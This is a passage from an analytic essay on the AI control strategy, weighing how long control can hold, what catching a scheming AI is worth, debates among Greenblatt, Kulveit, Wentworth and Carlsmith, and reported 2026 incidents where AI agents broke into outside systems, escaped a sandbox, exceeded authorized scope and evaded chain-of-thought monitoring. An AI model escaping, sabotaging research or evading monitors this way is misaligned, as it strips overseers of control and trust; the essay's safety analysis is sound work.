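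Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected such a time horizon to exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra probably reached about 30 minutes in September 2026, roughly three years early.

Half an hour is far short of the three months of unreadable thought at which Greenblatt and Shlegeris believed control could work. If three months means about 500 hours of work, the difference is a factor of 1,000, or ten doublings, which would take more than three years at four months per doubling. But progress overtook these researchers' own forecast of this ability within months, so an extrapolation that assumes steady growth is not very reliable. If this kind of reasoning is improving faster than other abilities, the gap could be narrower than the several doublings suggested by METR's usual chart.

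### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Dividing a gap by today's pace gives the right window only if the pace holds. It will increase if AI contributes enough to its own improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this feedback would be strong enough to keep progress accelerating without any more human researchers or computing power. In their model, this requires

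return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort spent on improving them have both been roughly tripling each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number, and estimate the effect of better algorithms on capability at about 6.5. The effect of capability on research then has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

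To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over those 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would require a roughly tenfold gain, and they think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

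This is somewhat reassuring about 2026, but less so about the window, which lies in the future. The 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was probably growing. The 15% is also uncertain. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine authors call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and say that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Progress could also accelerate for a while and then stall. Suppose training an AI involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if it made that process free, training would still cost half as much, and further progress would depend on improving the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think such spurts are likely, since AI will be better at some parts of the work than at others. Shortages of good data, human judgment or computing power for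 experiments could similarly end an acceleration.

A brief acceleration in AI progress may be as bad for the control strategy as an intelligence explosion. If the gap is three doublings wide, progress has to speed up only long enough to cross it. At three times the present pace, this would take four months, and a stall afterwards would not help much.

An acceleration might also be limited to tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. It could make control harder, because hacking is similar to programming, whereas much safety research is hard to check. AI's dangerous skills could then quickly outgrow developers' ability to control them, while the useful abilities developers were waiting for improved at the old pace.

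So far, AI's independent contributions to algorithms look modest. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) lists several people, including Greenblatt, who think that AI agents have found only the easy improvements. METR tested six AI models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already made the training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* (2026) reports that the models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, made only small contributions. They started from a version that people had already heavily improved, so most of the easy improvements had been made.

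OpenAI's figures from November also support this. According to Infobae, its researchers' agents were doing 11 times as much work per person as in May. Yet *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article, reports that the best models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of the Epoch index. Epoch's own figure since late 2024 is 14 points a year. If the gap were 14 points wide, AI would cross it in twelve months at Epoch's pace and in a little over ten at OpenAI's. The two figures cover different periods, so this small difference may not reflect a real acceleration. However, much of the agents' extra work will have gone into models that OpenAI has not finished yet.

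### When useful AI builds the next AI

When the window opens, AI will by definition be far more helpful to researchers than it is now, including those building its successors. In February 2025, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that within four years AI could do everything needed to run an AI company, and a 50% chance that it could within eight. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, which is earlier than either date, though such a system might not be able to run the whole company.

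Greenblatt's median guess was that progress would then become about 20 times faster for some months or years. He expected algorithms to improve by a factor of between 100,000 and a million in the first year. At the threefold annual improvement that Cunningham and colleagues assume, that would take ten to thirteen years. He was very uncertain, and gave a one-in-four chance that progress would be barely faster, most likely because the AI researchers would all be waiting for the same limited supply of chips.

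If the pace did become 20 times faster at the start of the window, three doublings that would otherwise take a year would take 18 days, too little time to complete three months of set-up. Other forecasters expect a smaller speed-up. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Highly accurate general forecasters gave 8%. A threefold acceleration would still shorten a twelve-month window to four months.

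Useful AI speeds up both capability research and safety research, but the two effects don't quite cancel out. Consider a gap that would last twelve months at the ordinary pace. If AI speeds up both kinds of research by the same factor, the gap becomes shorter but still allows twelve months' worth of safety research. The set-up time doesn't shrink, however, so developers end up with less than that. They get more than twelve months' worth only if they speed up safety research much more than capability research.

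The next table assumes that they do. Safety research runs at 30 times its ordinary speed throughout, and set-up takes three months.

| Speed-up of capability research | Window | Time left after set-up | Safety research completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 9 months | 22.5 years' worth |
| 2-fold | 6 months | 3 months | 7.5 years' worth |
| 3-fold | 4 months | 1 month | 2.5 years' worth |
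| 4-fold | 3 months | None | None |

If capability research speeds up even twofold, developers lose two-thirds of the safety work they could otherwise have done. Safety research is unlikely to speed up far more than capability research without deliberate effort, because the two need similar skills and often the same computers. A company would have to give most of its AI labor to safety and choose not to develop its strongest product.

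Greenblatt thinks control could plausibly hold through the initial automation if it were slowed somewhat, and perhaps even at full speed. He doubts it could hold for long after that if the AIs were all misaligned. So the hope for a window of several years depends mainly on developers slowing down.

### Using AI to buy delay

Redwood Research replies that useful AI can also lengthen the window. Such AI could produce risk assessments that outsiders can understand and check, help governments enforce their policies, and find ways to make restrictions easier to accept, such as better methods of tracking who has large amounts of computing power. If this persuaded or compelled other developers to wait, the leaders would have less reason to hurry. Greenblatt and Shlegeris eventually want superintelligence, but they think it could wait for decades while weaker AIs solved many problems.

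They add that a company or movement with political influence would find it somewhat harder, but not much harder, to use that influence to secure delay than to secure money or computing power. This seems optimistic, because companies welcome money and computing power, whereas a delay may make them lose their position and works only if competitors also accept it. OpenAI's temporary pauses in 2026 show that a developer can stop some of its work for a while, but agreeing with rivals to stop for years is much harder.

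People who are not thinking about control can also cause delay. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. If progress keeps depending on more computing power, such opposition could lengthen the window by slowing every developer in the country, but it could also shrink an American lead over developers elsewhere.

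The set-up-time argument applies to politics as well as to research. An AI might draft an international agreement in an hour and a convincing report on the risks in a day, but governments would still have to negotiate the agreement, pass laws and train inspectors. If that takes two years and the window lasts one, this work would have to be well under way before useful AI arrived, when there would be less evidence to persuade anyone that it was necessary.

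## Does catching a misbehaving AI give humanity another try?

Yudkowsky argues that nobody can learn from a failure at the first critical try. But a developer who catches a scheming AI before it does fatal damage can learn from the failure, because everyone is still alive. For this reason, Greenblatt and Shlegeris aim, in Redwood Research's 2024 essay, to ensure that a scheming AI won't cause a catastrophe before someone catches it, rather than to build safeguards that hold forever. They advise anyone testing safeguards to count a catch as a win. They expect a catch to make a shutdown far more likely, because it would be clear that something was seriously wrong. Whether humanity gets another try depends on what people do with that evidence.

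### What a catch is worth

Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* counts an AI as caught only if the developer is extremely confident that the model it is actually using, not just a similar one, deliberately took actions that could have led to catastrophe. An attempt can also fail without the AI being caught, for instance because one copy doesn't go along with what another copy started. People survive that too, but they learn nothing from it, and the AI can try again.

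The simplest response to catching a misbehaving model is to stop using it. Greenblatt and Shlegeris admit that this sounds like an absurdly weak request, but they want companies to commit to it in advance. Once a model is caught, many people will have reasons to oppose a shutdown, including customers whose contracts penalize the company if the model is unavailable. They argue that a developer who would shut down a schemer can still reasonably run a model that might be one, if the developer thinks scheming is unlikely, say 10%, or if the people in charge disagree about the danger and this is the best compromise they can reach.

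A developer might instead keep using the model and try to learn from the attempt. It could see which safeguards worked, repair the weaknesses that the AI exploited, and search old records for attempts that it missed. Suppose the safeguards catch 99% of attempts and the other 1% succeed. If the developer learns nothing, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 63% for 100 attempts. If every catch halves the chance that the next attempt succeeds, the total is only about 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on, or 2%, however many attempts the AI makes. If every catch reduces the chance by just a tenth, the total comes to nearly 10%. Catching an AI repeatedly is therefore reassuring only if the developer learns a lot each time.

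A developer that catches its AI misbehaving also learns that the AI is a schemer, which may have seemed unlikely before. In Redwood Research's worked example, the developer starts with a 25% chance that the AI is scheming and a 10% chance that a schemer would escape, for an overall risk of 2.5%. It then catches the AI, finds that several safeguards would each have stopped the attempt, and improves them. The AI is now certain to be a schemer, but the chance that a schemer would escape has fallen to 2%, so the overall risk is too, slightly lower than before.

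This story is optimistic, as its authors acknowledge. The chance of scheming rose fourfold, so the chance of escape had to fall at least fourfold to keep the risk from rising. If the chance of scheming had started at 5%, the chance of escape would have had to fall twentyfold. In a later essay, *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, Redwood Research guesses that continuing to use a known schemer would add one to five times the risk that the developer had already taken before the first catch, and recommends doing so only in desperate circumstances.

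### The AI's own critical try

The risk of being caught also makes things harder for the AI. If it makes a serious attempt and fails, people may shut it down or guard it much more closely, so it too has a strong reason to succeed the first time.

An AI that can't tell early use from late use can't avoid early checks by making many attempts to attack. Suppose it makes 1,000 attempts over the whole time that a developer uses it. If the developer carefully checks the first 0.25% of its work, there is a 92% chance that at least one attempt falls in that part, though the checkers might still overlook it. An AI that attacks only once or twice will probably avoid the early check, but it then has to choose its moment well.

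If people fail their critical try, nobody is left to try again, but an AI's failure is final only if people respond in a way that prevents another attempt. If a company repairs one weakness and carries on, the AI or a later model with similar motives gets another try. A schemer could fail clumsily on purpose to make its developer overconfident or lead it to spend effort on the wrong safeguards. Redwood Research thinks this would rarely work against a developer that took the possibility into account.

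Redwood Research has also become less confident that people will respond well. *Handling schemers* concedes that companies with strong evidence of attempted escapes "won't necessarily stop deploying" their AIs. At a minimum, it says, a company should tell the public and stop virtually all use of models at least as capable as the one it caught. The company should resume using such a model only if independent experts conclude that doing so is its best way to reduce risk. The essay predicts that companies that keep using known schemers won't be this responsible.

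### Could control suppress the warning?

In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit suggests that successful control could make people less safe, though he offers this as a guess, not an airtight argument. He thinks control makes little difference if alignment is going reasonably well. If alignment is failing, control may prevent the medium-sized accidents that would have frightened people into acting, while doing much less to prevent a takeover.

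Kulveit reasons that the world already resists takeover by any single agent. Overthrowing the Chinese government, for example, isn't easy. Most of the misaligned AIs that control stops would therefore have failed anyway, but in public, as a "warning shot" that people outside the company could not ignore. If the company's safeguards stop the AI first, Kulveit expects a bland announcement such as "our safety systems performed as designed". The company has a strong incentive to play the incident down, since the full story could threaten its existence.

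In the comments, Kulveit compares control to a dam that holds back small floods but not the largest ones. People feel safe and build houses near the river, and the damage is worse when a large flood comes. He also points to aviation, where fatal accidents led to regulation even when experts already knew of the underlying problems. He says he isn't proposing that anyone create warning shots on purpose. A commenter replies that Kulveit is still arguing against preventing them, and that this means leaving today's houses unprotected because other people might build foolishly tomorrow.

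Greenblatt takes the concern seriously but doubts that it makes control harmful overall. He would be surprised if the best way to get evidence of misalignment were to avoid looking for it. He also thinks an AI seeking power would have little reason to do anything conspicuous. It might instead sabotage research, manipulate the staff, or secretly run copies of itself on the company's computers. People outside the company wouldn't see any of this, so if the company doesn't catch it, probably nobody will. A successful escape could cause more alarm than one caught beforehand, but he thinks an escaped AI would be unlikely to kill people or do other obvious damage until it had a plausible chance of winning.

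Kulveit expects a fairly smooth range of incidents, from small to catastrophic, because even quite clever AIs will make mistakes when they try to hide. He adds that a company's safety team might know exactly what its AI had attempted while the public knew nothing, and he doubts the company would then shut the AI down. Greenblatt has other reasons for supporting control, such as getting useful work out of AIs that may be schemers, and says he would be much less enthusiastic about it if evidence of misbehavior were the only benefit.

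### How long did the companies stop?

In 2026, AIs from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems. These incidents are an imperfect test of this disagreement, because none was a confirmed takeover attempt and so none was a catch in Redwood Research's sense. But they gave both companies clear evidence that their AIs would do seriously harmful things that nobody had authorized.

On August 7, OpenAI said it would slow development of Astra and pause internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On August 18, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was pausing its frontier training efforts and moving resources to safety. OpenAI later explained in *Path to Astra* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release,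 and had kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers on September 3.

The attack on Hugging Face was only part of the reason for the August pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, and OpenAI says Astra had no part in the attack. The company was therefore responding partly to what a model could do, and it might have slowed down somewhat even if no AI had misbehaved.

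September's pause is a better test because it followed a specific escape. A research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI contained it and stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it restarted reinforcement learning and its own internal use of these models on October 1. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some got out through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions.

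OpenAI disclosed this on October 23, three weeks after it had resumed training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year had found other weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Redwood Research's minimum standard is meant for evidence of scheming, so OpenAI had not broken it. Even so, OpenAI wanted to restart soon, and the repairs, as OpenAI describes them, mostly improved containment and did little to change the models' motives.

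In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. This is close to what advocates of control hope for, since the company found the problem itself and gave up a release. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates the next version's launch to November 17, only about seven weeks after the report. In some tests, that version was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring than GPT-6 Astra.

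To learn from the July attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. That looks like excellent progress from a single incident. But if the report about GPT-6.1 Astra is right, the planned successor again had trouble staying within its limits, so fixing a problem in one model may not prevent it in the next.

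At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On September 12, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Neither company promised to slow down if the other didn't.

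The US government did not want to force them to. President Trump said on September 26 that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported. Three days later he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

### Which side do the incidents support?

OpenAI's behavior before the attack fits Kulveit's argument fairly well. The company did little about the early warnings and slowed down only after its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have caught the agents in time. If it had been running and had done so, the break-in would probably not have happened, and the public might have heard nothing about the agents' behavior.

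However, companies that looked for misbehavior found much that outsiders had missed. Anthropic discovered its break-ins that way, and The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's wider review led it to inform more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity tied to its agents. Both cases illustrate Greenblatt's point that a failure can happen outside a company without becoming a public warning. Both were also detected after the fact, and Kulveit says he is more optimistic about this kind of detection than about other control measures.

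The incidents fit less well with Greenblatt's expectation that AIs would cause few public accidents until they were close to winning. The agents that attacked Hugging Face caused a very public one while trying to pass a test. He was mainly thinking of AIs that seek power strategically, and these agents were not doing that, but the accident still produced a reaction. By September, OpenAI was willing to stop training over an escape that it had contained, probably partly because the July attack had made it more alert.

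Kulveit's argument also depends on warning shots provoking a strong response from society, and the response to this one has so far been weak. He could reasonably say the incident was too small, since nobody died. But then it is hard to know how large an accident would have to be, and a larger one would come from an AI that was harder to stop.

The pauses show that a leading company will give up some training time and a planned release when its AIs misbehave, but they are much weaker evidence that it would hold back from building uncontrollable AI. OpenAI stopped for days or weeks to deal with problems it could fix, then continued towards more capable models. With uncontrollable AI there would be no adequate safeguards to install, so a company would have to wait until it had a reliable way to align the AI, perhaps for years, while its rivals decided whether to wait too. It might also have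 to stop without having caught the AI misbehaving, because an AI that can defeat every feasible safeguard can probably avoid being caught.

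## Is a later critical try easier to pass?

Control can't contain every AI, so if development continues, people will eventually have to rely on an AI's motives. Postponing that moment gives them more time to learn about alignment, but they will probably face a stronger AI then. The later try is easier only if their understanding improves faster than the problem gets harder. Advocates of control hope it will, because contained AIs could do much of the research.

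### What could people do with controlled AIs?

Greenblatt lists several uses in his dialogue with Habryka, *How useful is "AI Control" as a framing on AI X-Risk?* The most direct is to make the early useful AIs so trustworthy that people could safely hand them full power. Such AIs would have to be either good successors to humanity or strongly corrigible, meaning they reliably accept correction. The critical try would then probably be as easy as it can get, because people would face it with an AI barely strong enough to be useful, after studying it behind safeguards.

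Controlled AIs could also work out how to control or align much more powerful AIs, which could then take on far more ambitious tasks. Greenblatt thinks a method that works at every level of capability might be very hard to find, but that weaker methods could be enough. This plan requires better research because people would face a stronger AI.

A third use is to delay the try for a long time. People could use controlled AIs for most of what they wanted from powerful AI, such as making huge amounts of money, and work with governments to stop anyone from building stronger ones. The AIs might help by demonstrating misalignment more clearly. Greenblatt nicknames this plan "human-ish-level AI and bombs go a long way", which suggests that it might involve force as well as persuasion. He also mentions emulating human brains on computers and enhancing human intelligence biologically, but expects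 both to be very hard to speed up without extremely capable AIs.

All these plans leave some problems for later AIs to solve. Greenblatt argues that this is acceptable because future researchers with AI assistants will be able to do everything today's researchers can, and more, so they can do a better job of any work that would help people move beyond control.

Habryka says this is perhaps the part of the approach that frightens him most. He thinks it is very easy to go wrong when reasoning that people should first make themselves smarter and then decide what to do. Control researchers get better results from more capable AIs, so they will constantly want to build them. The people who have the AIs first will also have strong reasons to resist a slowdown. Greenblatt agrees that it would be embarrassing for a developer to reach this point without a plan, and says people should start on the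 planned work now to show that it is feasible. He would also prefer immediate, serious limits on building larger models, if those were achievable.

Greenblatt is probably right that AIs will greatly increase the amount of research, but the extra research helps only if somebody can tell which of it is correct.

### Research that looks right

The alignment researcher John Wentworth built an objection to control around this problem in January 2025, in *The Case Against AI Control Research*. In the course of events that he considers typical:

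1. A developer builds an early AI that can greatly speed up research, and its alignment team asks the AI how to align a superintelligence.
2. The AI produces "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong.
3. The team can't check the work properly. The decisive test would be to build a superintelligence that way, which could kill everyone, and the team has worked only with weaker AIs.
4. The team believes that it has solved the problem. The developer builds the superintelligence, and anyone who discovers the mistake does so too late.

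This can happen even if no AI schemes and the developer's safeguards work perfectly throughout. In some of Wentworth's variations, the AI flatters the team by finding clever arguments for the team's favorite ideas. In another, a researcher asks the AI to criticize its own proposal and receives reassuring arguments with fatal flaws. Even if someone examines the AI and correctly concludes that it isn't scheming, its research may still be wrong.

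Wentworth hears many researchers put the risk of doom at 2% to 20%, because they think that is roughly how likely an early AI is to scheme successfully. He finds the range sensible for that danger but thinks most of the risk lies elsewhere. Suppose the risk from early schemers is 10%, and that people who survive it have a 50% chance of wrongly believing that they have aligned a superintelligence. The total risk of catastrophe is

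10% + (90% × 50%) = 55%

Perfect control would remove the 10% risk from the first danger, but it would reduce the total only to 50%, because the people it saved would still face the second danger. Halving the chance of the mistaken belief would reduce the total to 32.5%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why someone who shares Wentworth's expectations would give control a low priority.

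He also considers a longer chain, in which several generations of AI separate the first useful one from superintelligence. People then have to get each generation to help solve the alignment problems of the next. With four such steps, each with an independent 90% chance of going well, all four would go well about 66% of the time.

Shlegeris replied that this was a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but a very unconvincing argument for giving control less than, say, 20% of all safety research effort. It seemed to him close to common sense that people should stop early schemers from escaping or massively sabotaging research, and he put some of the burden of proof on skeptics. He hadn't justified a numerical estimate of how much this matters, partly because the effects are complicated. For instance, escaped schemers might push developers into building an uncontrollable superintelligence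 they would otherwise have avoided.

Shlegeris also counts getting useful research out of schemers as part of control, though researchers had mostly studied how to prevent sudden disasters. He would like people to work too on the separate problem of getting good research out of AIs that *aren't* scheming, which is central to Wentworth's story.

Another participant in the discussion objected that better ways of getting research out of AIs would speed up superintelligence at least as much as alignment. One answer is that preventing sabotage speeds up only the research that a schemer would otherwise have sabotaged. Schemers may prefer to hold back on safety research. They would also find it easier to hold back there than on capabilities research, where success is easier to measure. However, an early schemer might want alignment solved to protect itself, since a later superintelligence could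 wipe it out too.

About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that Shlegeris had not really argued against the core of his critique, and that he himself had not argued strongly against Shlegeris's central claim. Wentworth expects scheming in early useful AIs to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, while Shlegeris expects the opposite. They had identified this as the source of their disagreement but had not debated it.

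Neither position rules out the other's main concern. A developer that lets its AIs sabotage alignment research will get worse research, so control can be necessary even if slop is the larger danger. But if Wentworth is right about slop, a developer can use control to postpone the critical try and be no better prepared when it arrives.

### Honest mistakes that nobody catches

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute raise a similar worry in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They examine a plan in which each generation of AI helps people judge whether the next is scheming. They assume that the first generation isn't scheming and that the AIs never deliberately sabotage the work.

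They are concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge badly in systematic ways. One such task is deciding how much to infer about a future AI's motives from a laboratory result. Another is combining many pieces of evidence into a single estimate of risk, because the pieces may share a mistake.

A calculation shows how much a shared mistake can matter. Suppose a developer runs five tests, each of which would miss a schemer 20% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is

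0.2⁵ = 0.00032

or about 1 in 3,000. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all five tests depend on the same false assumption and would therefore all fail. The chance of missing the schemer rises to slightly over 5%, more than 150 times as high. Each test may still be as good as its designers thought.

People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the ones in AI-led research to be harder to spot. If developers train AIs to produce work that people approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be those that people miss. AIs may also make strange mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an AI might write a test for scheming and give the file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the AI being tested. Copies of the same model are also likely to share blind spots.

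Scientists usually correct such errors by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through a medium called the aether, and physicists gave up the idea after later experiments and theory. Developers can't count on another try if their error leads them to trust a misaligned AI that is strong enough to take over.

Carlsmith is more hopeful. In the comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he says much alignment research is comparable to biology, physics or computer science, where people have a decent record of judging results. Developers could begin with research they can test by experiment, and the essay proposes using AIs on a huge scale to improve how people evaluate the rest. This is a sensible order, and control gives developers more time for it. But at some point they have to trust the improved methods on questions where they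 can't independently check whether those methods work.

### From AIs that can't take over to AIs that can

Even good research on weaker AIs might not carry over to the period that Yudkowsky and Soares call After, when an AI could really take over. Researchers might try to trick a weaker AI into believing it can already take over, or study its internal workings to predict what it would do. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that researchers would need a theory of how the AI thinks to know whether the tricked AI was thinking as it would if the opportunity were real. They could not fully test that theory until an AI had a real opportunity. The AI's mind might also change as it became superintelligent, or it might build successors that think differently. Control lets researchers study stronger AIs before an AI can take over, but a schemer that knows it can't get past the safeguards still has good reason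 to behave well.

One reply is that people will give AIs responsibility gradually, over several generations of AIs. To surprise everyone at the end, the AIs would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. That seems unlikely if developers investigate each failure properly. The argument is less reassuring if they only train away the symptoms they notice, because the remaining misalignment will be harder to detect.

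In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith answers that people sometimes do learn enough from safer cases, as with the moon landing, though he doesn't treat this as proof that they can with AI. He adds an everyday example in a later essay on giving AIs safe motives. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had one.

That essay also describes what such learning would require for AI. Carlsmith calls a situation dangerous if an AI in it has a real option to cause catastrophe, and safe if researchers can test the AI there without that risk. He divides the problem into four steps:

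1. Get the AI to follow instructions in safe situations, which requires people to judge accurately whether it is doing so.
2. Make sure that the AI isn't faking this good behavior.
3. Make sure that it goes on following instructions in dangerous situations.
4. Make sure that the instructions rule out attempts to seize power.

He considers the second step the hardest, because a competent schemer tries to behave exactly like an AI with safe motives. The first step leaves some room for error, since an AI that learns to cheat on its tasks won't necessarily try to kill everyone. If the first two steps succeed, the third becomes much easier, because the AI is no longer hiding problems that might arise when it moves to dangerous situations. He expects the fourth to be comparatively easy.

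Carlsmith doesn't claim to have a solution and isn't sure this outline counts as a plan. But researchers studying an AI have some advantages over psychologists studying people. They can put the AI through a vast number of situations at computer speed, change its training, and see exactly how its behavior changes. Carlsmith thinks that with enough effort, it may not be very hard to reach the point where we would trust a roughly human-level AI with a chance to take over the world more than we would trust a person.

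On his account, a later try may be harder because, as AIs become more capable, researchers will have fewer safe ways to test and learn about them unless safeguards improve as quickly. For example, a superintelligence that was good enough at manipulation might be dangerous to talk to for long. But a later try may also be easier, because success with one dangerous AI is some evidence that the method works, and the aligned AI can then help align the next one.

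Both considerations favor making the critical try with the weakest AI that would be useful afterwards, as soon as the research is good enough. A developer that waits until its safeguards are about to fail will have had more time, but its AI will be harder to study and there will be fewer safe ways to study it.

### The doomed climber

Some philosophers have argued that delaying failure can be worse than letting it happen early. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne begin with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. Refusing would be kinder, because she would only break a few bones if she fell now and might die if she fell later.

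Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. They define a failure as an event that is directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have reached at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

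If all four premises are true, people should not adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle because the conclusion is hard to accept, but rejecting it means deciding which premise is false. Control fits the third premise well because it is meant to let developers run stronger AIs than they otherwise safely could.

The second premise is doubtful here. The authors concede in a footnote that if damage has a maximum, the argument works only up to the height at which a fall might be fatal. Very dangerous AI has already reached that height. If such an AI would kill everyone without safeguards, a later catastrophe would be little or no worse, and people would have gained the time in between.

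The argument is stronger if the early failure would be survivable, as in Kulveit's case for warning shots. But the climber who falls from four feet may get up and start climbing again, and then the early fall hasn't saved her. Let *f* be the chance that development with control eventually ends in catastrophe. Without control, suppose there is an early accident that people survive. Let *c* be the chance that they carry on anyway, and *g* the chance that carrying on ends in catastrophe. If the accident itself does little harm by comparison, control is the better choice when

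*f* < *c* × *g*

If *g* is 60%, the result depends heavily on how people would react to the accident:

| Chance that people carry on after an early accident | Control is better if its eventual risk is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 60% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 10% | 6% |

People should therefore be wary of control if they think a moderate disaster would almost certainly end dangerous AI development, but they have much less reason to be if they expect development to resume soon afterwards. Control does better still if the early failure might itself kill everyone. A 40% chance of that raises the figure in the middle row from 30% to 58%.

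The first premise, that failure is certain, sets *f* at 100%, so control can't be the better option. But the delay is meant to lower *f*. If people use it to solve alignment, the later try may not fail.

Cappelen and colleagues expect this hope to fail for three reasons. Safety measures depend on fallible people. Near-perfect safety becomes steadily harder to achieve, while causing damage doesn't require the same precision. Even if safety and danger stay roughly balanced, danger will sometimes temporarily outweigh safety.

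These three reasons are good grounds for not relying on containment forever, since even a 1% yearly chance of catastrophic failure adds up to about 39% over 50 years. They are less convincing against alignment, because nobody has to keep stopping an AI that doesn't want to cause a catastrophe. Alignment would still have to be reliable and extend to later AIs, but they don't show that this is impossible.

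People could also use the delay to stop development. The authors call it somewhat naive to hope that a failure would end development forever, but admit that they have no conclusive argument against it. They also list the possibility that people will choose not to develop super powerful AI among the replies that deserve further work. Pausing at a level that the best safeguards can barely contain would not be enough, since people who kept running such AIs would still face the yearly risk.

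The authors also warn that if AI seems safe, it will attract more funding and progress faster. Control could easily have this effect, because it lets a company earn money from AIs it would otherwise be afraid to use. Their argument shows that a developer needs some use for the delay beyond building the next model, but it doesn't show that control is harmful.

### Can AIs do this research yet?

Researchers tested AI on two quite different kinds of research in 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten known kinds of bad behavior in other models, including deception, power seeking, and sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. The work came from Anthropic, with a co-author at UC Berkeley.

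Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed ways to train a small model, and learned from one another's results. Each method had about half an hour of training on one chip. The agents could not copy behavior from a stronger model, and the experimenters rejected any method that significantly worsened the small model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

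The experimenters scored a method on three to five tests by the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

share = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that improved from 40% to 70% would get 0.5. The experimenters combined the shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving on some tests and ignoring another. They also hid one more test from the agents.

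The agents' top method improved the hidden test score on all ten problems, and the methods they selected also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and their ideas covered seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents because the researchers could not see results and try again, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so developers could afford many attempts.

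The experiment most relevant to the control strategy used a weaker AI to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of its behavior. The released version, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

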